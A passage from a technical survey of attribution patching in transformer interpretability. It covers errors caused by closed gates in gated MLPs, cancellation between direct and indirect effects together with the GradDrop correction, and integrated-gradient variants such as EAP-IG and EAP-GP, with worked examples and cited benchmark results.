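| −1 | −4.20 | −0.36 | −4.16 | +0.42 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.20 | −2.78 | −3.16 | −3.25 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

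GELU flattens out much faster than SiLU. At −6 its estimate is practically zero, though it has the wrong sign. The largest wrong-sign estimates occur when the gate is only moderately closed, but their size is limited because the slope never falls below about −0.10 for SiLU or −0.13 for GELU. In this example, the wrong-sign estimate for SiLU never exceeds about +0.65, roughly a sixth of the exact effect. An estimate of that size might still put the unit on a shortlist for exact testing, but one from a tightly closed gate probably wouldn't.

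The dip can also matter for a unit's ordinary behaviour. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) notes that researchers often treat SiLU and GELU as essentially ReLU, but reports clear exceptions in trained models. When the gate signal is negative but close to zero, the gate's output is slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the unit's contribution. The constructed unit would raise the metric by up to 0.28 logits in this state, and lower it by almost 4 when the gate signal is 4.

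The same paper points out that a gated unit can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the sign of $u$. The same unit can therefore be inhibitory on one prompt and not on another. If $u$ were −2 instead of 2 in the example, the exact effect and the estimate would change sign but keep their size, as in the attention example.

### Choosing the node

The simplest way to avoid the closed-gate error is to patch $h$ instead of $g$ or $u$. The runs on the two prompts already contain the clean and corrupted values of $h$, so the change in $h$ is exact. In the first example, the change of +7.89 multiplied by the gradient of −0.5 gives −3.94, which is the exact effect. The QK fix works on the same principle.

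Kramár and colleagues do this for the MLP neurons in their Pythia experiments. Those MLPs have no gate, and each neuron's output is a function of a single input. They note that patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but the estimate of that effect is better after the activation function because the metric is closer to linear in the neuron's output. For averages over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and for other nodes that aren't immediately before a nonlinearity.

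In a gated MLP, the choice of node also changes the exact effect. Patching $h$ inserts the combined result of the corrupted $g$ and $u$, while patching $g$ leaves $u$ at its clean value. Suppose the clean prompt gives $g = -6$ and $u = 2$, and the corrupted prompt gives $g = 4$ and $u = -2$. Patching $g$ alone lowers the metric by 3.94, but patching $h$ raises it by 3.91 because the corrupted $u$ has the opposite sign. Both values are correct, but they measure the effects of different patches, so a researcher can't use the estimate at $h$ to learn what opening the gate does.

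Like the QK fix, patching $h$ does not improve the estimates for components in earlier layers. Suppose an earlier attention head moves the gate from −6 to 4. The estimate at $h$ is correct, but the gradient at the head's output still passes back through the closed gate. The head's exact effect is −3.94, but its estimate is still +0.12.

The same thing happens if the earlier component is another MLP unit. Suppose that unit's output rises from 0 to 5 and feeds into the later gate signal with a weight of 2. Patching the earlier unit after its own nonlinearity removes the error from that nonlinearity, but the later gate signal still goes from −6 to 4, so the estimate is again +0.12.

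Edges into a gated MLP have this problem too, because the MLP's input comes before the gate. An MLP equivalent of the QK fix for edges would recompute every $g$, $u$ and $h$ for each edge and multiply the changes in $h$ by their gradients. Done directly, this takes about $2\,d_{\text{mlp}}$ times as many multiplications per edge as plain edge attribution, where $d_{\text{mlp}}$ is the number of units in the layer. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 units per layer, the factor is nearly 29,000.

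LayerNorm is another possible source of the errors that remain after the activation, and Nanda suspected that it made his residual stream estimates inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the original GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and a control given ordinary fine-tuning. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate on the residual stream. This suggests that the errors come from attention, the MLPs or both, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects, and GPT-2's MLPs have no gates.

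### Measured errors before and after the activation

Zhang and Wang measured how much the choice of node matters in three models with ordinary GELU MLPs. They used prompts that ask for a fact and got the corrupted activations by replacing the token in the third position with a random one. Their metric was the log probability of the correct next token. For nodes before the activation function, they sampled 256 neurons per layer.

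| Model | MLP type | Node | Median first-order error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | GELU | Neuron before activation | 35.2% |
| Pythia-410M | GELU | Neuron after activation | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | GELU | Neuron before activation | 35.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | GELU | Neuron after activation | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 small | GELU | Neuron before activation | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SwiGLU | Output of the whole MLP | 45.6% |

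The median error was therefore about 33–35% before the activation and 4–6% after it, though they give no post-activation figure for GPT-2 small. In these ungated models, the exact effect of patching a neuron is the same before and after the activation, so the activation function is the obvious explanation for the difference.

This seems to conflict with their main claim, that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. The conflict is sharper in their results for 128 pre-activation neurons in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the model's last layer. With the raw logit as the metric, the error was still 33.3%, although only the final LayerNorm and the linear conversion to logits come after these neurons' outputs.

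Part of the disagreement may come from how they tested the local explanation. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, they estimated the error as $\frac{1}{2}f''(z)\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the change in $z$, and found that adding this to the estimate was worse than no correction. They also found almost no correlation between $f''(z)$ and the second derivative of the metric. But the chain rule gives

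$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial h^2}$$

where $h = f(z)$. The formula they tested leaves out $\partial m/\partial h$, the gradient of the metric at the neuron's output, which varies in size and sign between neurons. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if the activation function caused all of the error. For neurons patched after the activation, they themselves call the remaining path nearly linear and recommend plain attribution patching.

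The medians give little information about false negatives. An estimate near zero has a relative error of about 100%, and one with the wrong sign has an error above 100%. A median of 35% therefore means that at least half of the estimates were neither near zero nor wrong in sign. The rest could include many closed units that the patch opened, or very few. The medians also don't separate inhibitory neurons from supporting ones, or patches that switch a neuron on from patches that switch it off.

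### What researchers have measured in gated models

Zhang and Wang patched before the activation only in GELU models without gates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses SwiGLU, they patched the output of the whole MLP at once and got an error of 45.6%. Closed gates in that MLP can't have caused the error, because the output comes after all of the layer's gates and products. The error must come from later parts of the model, which contain other nonlinearities as well as gates. The size of the patch probably matters too, since patching the whole residual stream gave errors of 45.4% in Pythia-410M and 42.1% in GPT-2 small, neither of which has gated MLPs.

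Their results for attention heads indirectly indicate how often later gates cause errors. In the models with gated MLPs, the median error for a head was 5.4% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B, which uses GeGLU), compared with 4.1% in Pythia-410M and 5.1% in GPT-2 small. If patching a typical head opened many important closed gates, the errors in the gated models should be much larger. But these models differ in many other ways, and a median can't rule out large errors for the few heads that do open such gates.

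*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) comes closest to a direct test on gated units. Zhang, Zheng and Wang patched every MLP neuron in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement, using the logit difference as the metric. For Gemma, they report that plain attribution patching had an error of 1.5% on IOI, 1.8% on factual completion and 1.4% on agreement, with 30 groups of prompts per task.

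For the Qwen models, they report that in four of the six combinations of model and task, a researcher would not have to patch any neurons exactly to bring the average error down to 2%. In the other two, a researcher would have to patch 16 neurons per layer exactly, out of 17,408 per layer in the smaller model and 25,600 in the larger.

These percentages aren't comparable with the medians above. Zhang and colleagues add up the absolute errors of all neurons in a layer and divide by the sum of their absolute effects, so neurons with large effects count the most. A neuron that accounted for 5% of the total effect but was estimated at zero would add five percentage points to the error. Averages of 2% or less therefore suggest that large false negatives were rare in the layers they tested, at least on typical prompts.

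They don't say which of a gated unit's signals they patched, and they don't report separate results for $g$ and $u$. Patching $h$ would explain the small errors, because the gate's own nonlinearity then adds no error and a change to a single neuron's output is usually too small to open gates in later layers. If they did patch $h$, their result shows that estimates after the gate are accurate but doesn't measure the errors before it.

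Nobody seems to have published measurements of attribution patching on separate gate and up-projection nodes in SwiGLU or GeGLU models, although some may exist in work on other subjects. The formulas show that a closed gate can hide or reverse an effect, but not how often a clean gate is closed enough to do so, or how often a patch then opens it. To find out, researchers would need to patch $g$, $u$ and $h$ separately and record the clean value of $g$ each time. They would also need to keep the signs of the exact and estimated effects, because an average of absolute errors can't distinguish an inhibitory unit whose estimate is zero from one whose estimate makes it appear to support the answer.

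## Cancellation between direct and indirect effects, and GradDrop

Attribution patching can miss a component even when every gradient between it and the output is far from zero. Part of a patch's effect reaches the output directly and part passes through later layers, and the two parts can have opposite signs. If they nearly cancel, a moderate error in estimating one part can be as large as the total effect. Kramár and colleagues identify this as the other common cause of false negatives, besides saturation, and propose a correction called GradDrop.

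### How a moderate error hides an effect

To measure a component's direct effect, a researcher patches it and holds every later component at its clean value, so the change reaches the output only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the rest of the total:

$$E = E_{\text{direct}} + E_{\text{indirect}}$$

Suppose an inhibitory head directly lowers the metric by 1 logit on the clean prompt, and a unit in a later MLP responds to the head's output by adding 0.80 back. If a patch switches the head off, the direct effect is +1.00. The later unit also stops adding its 0.80, so the indirect effect is −0.80 and the exact total effect is +0.20.

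If the metric is the logit difference, the direct effect is easy to estimate because the final LayerNorm is the only nonlinearity on that path. The indirect effect also passes through the MLP, where the gradient is less reliable. In the table, the direct estimate stays at +1.00 while the indirect estimate varies.

| Estimated indirect effect | Error in the indirect effect | Estimated total | Result |
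|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 25% too small | +0.40 | Overestimate |
| −0.90 | 12.5% too large | +0.10 | Underestimate |
| −0.99 | 24% too large | +0.01 | False negative |
| −1.05 | 31% too large | −0.05 | Sign flip |

Ordinary curvature can produce errors of this size, even in a unit whose gate is open on the clean prompt. Suppose the later unit is a SwiGLU unit and the patch lowers its gate signal from 1 to 0. The gate's output falls by 0.73, but a linear estimate from the slope at the clean value gives a fall of 0.93. The estimated indirect effect is then −1.02, and the estimated total is −0.02.

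Write the exact indirect effect as $-r$ times the direct effect, and suppose the estimate makes it too large by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The ratio of the estimated total to the exact total is

$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E} = 1 - \frac{r}{1-r}\,\varepsilon$$

With $r = 0.8$, cancellation multiplies the relative error by 4, so an error of 25% reduces the estimate to zero. With $r = 0.95$, it multiplies the error by 19, so an error of about 5% is enough to reduce the estimate to zero. If the two parts had the same sign, the total would be +1.80, and the 24% error in the table would change the estimate by only 11%.

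### Why later layers offset a patch

Researchers have found that later layers often offset the removal of an earlier component by changing their output, which they call self-repair. Near-cancellation would be rare if direct and indirect effects were unrelated, but self-repair links them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Apart from the final normalisation, this sum is the indirect effect of the patch on the logit of the model's top answer.

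When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

By the formula above, if compensation is 70%, the estimate of the indirect effect would have to be off by 43% to reduce the total estimate to zero. Average self-repair therefore makes attribution patching less accurate but wouldn't often hide a component completely. Complete false negatives are more likely on prompts where compensation is nearly total.

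Such prompts do occur. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while running several models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. This difference is the indirect effect as defined here. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It was often much smaller or larger than the direct effect, and removing a head that directly supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

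The components that compensate also vary from token to token. In one test on Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed, for each token, the ten neurons in the last MLP layer that compensated most for a head. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. The gradient's error in the indirect effect can therefore change with the prompt. Their averages cover each head on the 2% of tokens where it most strongly supports the correct answer. They expect self-repair to have the opposite sign for heads that suppress the correct answer, but these averages don't test that.

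Later layers also offset earlier ones in unpatched runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scale.

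Cancellation is therefore probably a normal part of how many models work, but attribution patching doesn't necessarily get it wrong in most cases. A gradient estimates a linear response well, so if the compensation is nearly linear, the estimate of a small total can still be accurate. Patrawala and colleagues measured the angle between layer outputs, not the effect on a metric, so we can't tell from their result how large the error would be. Cancellation would also magnify the errors that Zhang and Wang trace to later layers.

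### How GradDrop works

GradDrop recalculates the estimates with one layer's gradient removed, so that effects passing through that layer can't cancel other effects. For a model with $L$ layers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and run a backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero at every token position. The gradient still flows past the layer along the residual stream.
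3. Multiply each node's change in activation by its new gradient. This gives an estimate $\hat{E}_\ell$ for every node in the model.
4. Repeat this for every layer, average the absolute values of each node's estimates and multiply the average by $L/(L-1)$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{L}{L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{E}_\ell\right| = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{E}_\ell\right|$$

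The rescaling makes up for the pass that removes the node's own layer, which always gives the node an estimate of zero. Without the rescaling, even a node with only a direct effect would get too low a score.

Suppose the inhibitory head from the example is in layer 5 of a 12-layer model, the compensating MLP unit is in layer 8, and the estimated indirect effect is −0.99.

| Layer that GradDrop removes | Number of layers | Estimate for the head |
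|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, which contains the head | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 8, which compensates | 1 | +1.00 |
| Any other layer | 10 | +0.01 |

The absolute values add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, half the exact effect of 0.20. Plain attribution patching gave 0.01. If four layers shared the compensation equally and each acted separately, the result would still be 0.10.

The improvement is smaller in deeper models, because only the passes that remove a compensating layer expose the hidden effect. With 36 layers, the depth of Pythia-12B, the same head scores 0.04. GradDrop can therefore move a node up the ranking without giving a good estimate of its effect size.

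GradDrop also raises the scores of some nodes that have little or no effect under exact patching. If the head's direct and indirect effects were exactly +1.00 and −1.00, patching would show no effect, but GradDrop would give the head a score of 0.09 in the 12-layer model. Kramár and colleagues argue that such large increases should be rare, because they require a lot of cancellation between paths.

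GradDrop can also lower a correct estimate. If a node's whole effect passes through three later layers in turn, removing any one of them makes the estimate zero. In a 12-layer model, the node's GradDrop score is then 8/11 of the plain estimate.

GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, but it takes $L$ backward passes where plain attribution patching takes one. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$. For a 36-layer model, that is 18.5 backward passes instead of 36. Removing layer $\ell$ doesn't change any gradient above it, so a researcher can run one ordinary backward pass, save the gradients, and restart from layer $\ell$ each time. GradDrop also works with the QK fix, which only needs the new gradients on the attention weights.

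### Results on neurons in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison of ranks on the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B, again with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. Across their experiments, it either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

To check whether cancellation had caused these errors, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The inhibitory head in the example has a ratio of 5. The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among nodes with a direct effect and 0 among all nodes.

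Ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 are strong signs of cancellation. A ratio of 5.35 means that the indirect effect had the opposite sign to the direct effect and was either 81% or 119% as large; the ratio uses absolute values, so it doesn't show which. An error in the indirect effect of 23% in the first case, or 16% in the second, would bring the estimate to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, errors of 9% and 8% would do the same.

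The ratio of 0 needs another explanation. A neuron at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, because its output can only get there through a later attention layer. There is no direct effect for its indirect effects to cancel, but they can cancel each other. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues write the plain estimate as a sum over paths, where each path $s$ is the set of later layers that the effect passes through. Removing layer $\ell$ leaves only the paths that avoid it:

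$$\hat{E} = \sum_{s}\hat{E}^{s}, \qquad \hat{E}_\ell = \sum_{s\,:\,\ell\notin s}\hat{E}^{s}$$

Suppose an earlier neuron affects the answer through attention heads in layers 8 and 10, with estimated effects of +1.00 and −0.99. The plain estimate is their sum, +0.01. Removing layer 8 leaves −0.99 and removing layer 10 leaves +1.00, so the GradDrop score in a 12-layer model is 0.19. Cancellation like this could explain why GradDrop helped the neuron with a ratio of 0, but Kramár and colleagues don't report that neuron's paths.

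The direct-effect ratio therefore can't detect every kind of cancellation. It can be 0 whether the indirect paths cancel each other or all have the same sign. The evidence for the mechanism also comes from one prompt pair and a few neurons that were chosen because GradDrop had helped them. A stronger test would compare the exact and estimated effects of each path, and would include neurons that GradDrop didn't help.

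GradDrop helps less on sets of prompts because, according to Kramár and colleagues, cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair. This agrees with the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. A neuron with an estimate near zero on one pair may have a large estimate on another, so its average can still be high enough to put it on a shortlist. The average hides a component only if its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel on most prompts.

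There seem to be few independent tests of GradDrop. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) compares its gradient method with a version of AtP\* that leaves out GradDrop.

### Cancellation within a layer

GradDrop removes a whole layer at a time, so it can't separate opposing effects that pass through the same layer. If both attention heads in the last example were in layer 8, removing that layer would remove both effects, and the neuron's score would stay at about 0.01. Real models may contain many small opposing effects like these. Rushing and Nanda suspect that when they remove a head, about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change their direct effects by small amounts that cancel out.

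The final LayerNorm can also compensate for a patch, and GradDrop never removes it. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and increases the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

### Why GradDrop cannot identify inhibition

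Because GradDrop averages absolute values, its score doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the metric. In the sign-flip case above, the estimated indirect effect was −1.05 and the plain estimate was −0.05. GradDrop raises the score to 0.14 in the 12-layer model, so a researcher is more likely to test the head exactly. Without that test, they wouldn't know that switching off the head helps the correct answer.

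Averaging the signed estimates wouldn't solve this. It would give +0.05 for that head, which has the right sign, but would fail when later layers compensate for more than the direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00, the indirect effect is −1.10, and attribution patching estimates both correctly. The plain estimate is then −0.10, the correct total. In the 12-layer model, removing the compensating layer gives +1.00, removing the head's own layer gives zero, and removing each of the other ten layers gives −0.10. These average to zero, so signed averaging would turn a correct estimate into a false negative.

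The separate estimates keep their signs until the averaging step. If the signs disagree, as they do in both of these cases, opposing paths affect the node and the sign of its effect is uncertain. A researcher could save the signed estimates and exactly patch the nodes where they disagree, but the published score combines the estimates into one positive number.

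## Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Integrated gradients is a more general correction than the QK fix or GradDrop. It averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations, so a flat region at the clean activation no longer determines the whole estimate. For a single component this recovers the exact effect, but it takes more compute than patching the component. The faster versions move many components at once, so they no longer estimate the effect of patching just one.

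### One component at a time

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to score the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image, against a neutral baseline such as a black image. For patching, the line runs from the clean activation $a$ to the corrupted activation $a'$, through the points $a + t(a'-a)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the metric changes along this line at the rate $(a'-a)^{\top}\nabla m$. Integrating the rate gives the total change:

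$$m(a') - m(a) = (a'-a)^{\top}\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt$$

The left side is the exact effect. Attribution patching replaces the integral with the gradient at $t = 0$. Integrated gradients approximates it with an average over $n$ points, for example the midpoints of $n$ equal steps:

$$\hat{E}_n = (a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla m\left(a + \frac{k-\frac{1}{2}}{n}(a'-a)\right)$$

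The estimate approaches the exact effect as $n$ grows.

In the two-token attention example, the gap falls from 8 to −2. Dividing this range into five equal steps puts the midpoints at gaps of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The slopes of the attention weight at these midpoints are 0.0009, 0.0066, 0.0452, 0.1966 and 0.1966, which average 0.0892. Multiplying this average by the change in the gap, −10, gives an estimated change in attention weight of −0.89, compared with a true change of −0.88.

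| Gradient taken at | Estimated change in weight | Estimated effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation only | −0.003 | +0.01 |
| 1 midpoint | −0.45 | +1.36 |
| 2 midpoints | −1.20 | +3.59 |
| 3 midpoints | −0.97 | +2.90 |
| 5 midpoints | −0.892 | +2.68 |
| 10 midpoints | −0.884 | +2.65 |
| Exact patching | −0.880 | +2.64 |

With one or two points, the result depends heavily on whether a point happens to fall where the softmax is steep.

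The same procedure also corrects the estimate for the closed gate in the SwiGLU example, where five midpoints give −3.95 against an exact effect of −3.94. Unlike the QK fix, it also accounts for later nonlinearities. For the two saturated heads in a row, five midpoints give +2.68 and ten give +2.09, against an exact effect of +2.07.

However, each step takes a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, five steps take 15 forward passes for each component, whereas patching the component exactly takes one. Zhang and Wang report that integrated gradients needs about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, and propose a multi-step second-order method that takes less compute. The one-component version is useful as a reference for other approximations, but running it on every component takes more compute than patching them all exactly.

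### Moving many components together

A researcher can save compute by interpolating many components' activations between the two prompts at the same time and computing all of their gradients in the same passes.

| Version | What moves at each step | Forward and backward passes for $n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Only that component | $n$ per component |
| One layer | Every component in the layer | $n$ per layer |
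| All activations | Every component in the model | $n$ |
| Input embeddings | The token embeddings, after which the model recomputes everything else | $n$ |

Moving components together changes the quantity that the estimate converges to. Suppose components $a$ and $b$ are in the same layer, both have an activation of 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the metric depends on them as

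$$m = -a + 3ab$$

Patching $a$ alone lowers the metric by 1, so $a$ is inhibitory here. The metric's slope with respect to $a$ is $-1 + 3b$. If $b$ moves too, this slope rises from −1 to +2 and averages +0.5. The joint estimate for $a$ is therefore +0.5, which has the wrong sign however many steps the researcher uses. Plain attribution patching correctly gives −1. The joint estimate for $b$ is +1.5, although patching $b$ alone has no effect.

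The two joint estimates add up to +2, which is the effect of patching both components at once. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Joint integrated gradients divides the effect of a combined patch among the components, and a component's share includes half of each of its interactions with the others. Up to second order, the joint estimate differs from the single-component effect of component $i$ by

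$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in component $i$ and $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to components $i$ and $j$. In the example, this is half of 3, which turns −1 into +0.5.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply integrated gradients to features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their nodes are these features plus an error term for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each layer has thousands of nodes, so patching them one by one would be slow. Instead, they estimate each node's effect with either the plain gradient or integrated gradients, and keep the nodes whose estimates pass a threshold.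 *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which reuses their code, describes the integrated version as more accurate than the plain one but says it takes slightly more compute.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) write in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the procedure goes through the model one layer at a time, because simultaneously moving nodes that feed into each other would give incorrect scores. This removes interactions between layers but not within a layer, as in the example above. If there is no corrupted prompt, Marks and colleagues use zero as the replacement value, so an inhibitory feature that is off on the prompt has zero effect, even under exact patching.

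Moving all activations at once adds a further distortion. Hanna and colleagues found a version that does this in AutoCircuit, a software package for finding circuits. It blends each node's current output with its corrupted output, but the current output already reflects the blending of earlier nodes. Suppose one node copies another, and both go from 0 to 1. Halfway along the path, the first node outputs 0.5. The second receives 0.5 and moves halfway from there to 1, so it outputs 0.75.

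### Edge attribution patching and EAP-IG

The best-known joint version scores edges and builds on edge attribution patching (EAP). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP to find circuits. EAP applies the attribution-patching formula to every edge, averages the results over prompt pairs, and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

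EAP recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand about as well as or better than a slower method based on exact patching, but its scores were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, EAP scores were only weakly related to exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest score and gradually moved its activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The metric rose slightly overall, so the edge's clean activity was inhibitory on these prompts. The slope fell along the way, and EAP overestimated the effect, though the large score still made this inhibitory edge easy to find.

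EAP fails completely if the metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean output and the gradient comes from the clean prompt. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities $q$ are from the clean probabilities $p$:

$$D = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_w} = q_w - p_w$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ in the patched model. On the clean prompt $q = p$, so every derivative is zero, and by the chain rule every EAP score is zero too. For example, if there are two possible tokens and a patch lowers the correct one's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.368, but the EAP estimate is 0. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal steps between the two logit differences gives an estimate of 0.367.

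Averaging makes KL divergence usable, but it doesn't help identify inhibition. The divergence can't fall below its clean value of zero, so removing either an inhibitory or a supporting component raises it.

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the clean prompt, $x$, with those of the corrupted prompt, $x'$, and runs the whole model on each blend. The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

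$$\hat{E}_{u\to v} = (a'_u - a_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_v\, m\left(x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at $v$'s input. They use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

The formula multiplies the change in an internal activation by a gradient averaged over blended prompts. As the embeddings change, the activation doesn't generally move in a straight line or at a constant rate, so the change and the average gradient correspond to different paths. Suppose the gap in the two-token head is 8, 8, 7, 5 and 0 at the five blends. The average slope is then 0.052, and the estimated effect of the patch is +1.55 instead of +2.64, even if no other component matters. If the gap only starts to fall very near the corrupted prompt, all five slopes are close to zero and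 the false negative remains. Every other component also changes with the blend, which adds interactions like those in the $a$ and $b$ example.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and compared its scores with exact edge patching. On every task, its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than EAP's did, with a correlation always above 0.8. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and both methods' errors were much larger than the difference between them. Across all edges, EAP-IG's ranking matched that of exact patching less closely than EAP's did. It matched more closely only among about the 50 top-ranked edges.

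EAP-IG's main advantage was faithfulness. A circuit is a set of edges, and it is faithful if the model keeps its behaviour when every other edge carries its corrupted activation. On all six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least about as faithful as EAP's. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

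Averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as or better than EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the two-token example, this average gives +1.58, or 60% of the effect. If the patch moved the gap from 8 to −8, both ends would be saturated and the estimate would again be almost zero.

A circuit can also score higher on faithfulness because it leaves out inhibitory components. On a task that asks for a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while circuits found by exact patching scored much lower. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have achieved this by omitting important heads that lower the metric.

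### Choosing a path around flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path wastes steps in saturated regions. For an edge they examined on IOI, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method chooses a path that depends on the model:

1. Start at the clean activation, $\gamma_0 = a$.
2. Calculate the gradient $d_j$ of the squared distance between the model's output at $\gamma_j$ and its output with the corrupted activation.
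3. Move one unit of length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest, $\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - d_j/\lVert d_j\rVert$.
4. After five steps, average the gradient of the metric over the points on the path and multiply by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

Paths other than the straight line can also give an exact answer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats integrated gradients as one member of a family of path methods that all satisfy completeness. These methods multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the whole difference, which gives the right total only if the steps are equal and lie along the straight line. Because each of its steps has a length of one, its path also may not end at the corrupted activation.

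Avoiding flat regions can therefore make the estimate too large. If all five points in the two-token example fell at gaps between 1 and −1, the average slope would be about 0.22 and the estimated effect would be +6.7, compared with a true effect of +2.64. A flat stretch of a straight path doesn't bias the estimate, because the metric doesn't change there, but it leaves fewer of the five points for the steep part.

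These objections concern the size of the estimate. EAP-GP may still rank edges well, and its circuits were more faithful than those of the other two methods. These are the results for GPT-2 small when each circuit leaves out 97.5% of the edges:

| Method | IOI: faithfulness | IOI: time | Greater-than: faithfulness | Greater-than: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
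| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP's gain over EAP-IG was small on the greater-than task, where the model completes a year that has to be later than one in the prompt, and on a gender-bias task (92.7% against 90.8% for EAP-IG). Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, but giving EAP-IG the same time might not close the gap, since Hanna and colleagues found little benefit beyond three steps. The evidence for EAP-GP consists of faithfulness and overlap with circuits found by hand, and neither measures how close its scores are to the exact effects of single edges.

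### EAP and EAP-IG on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and models. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the logit difference of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when every component has its corrupted activation. They then build a series of circuits $C_k$, each containing a fraction $k$ of the edges, and combine the results into two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

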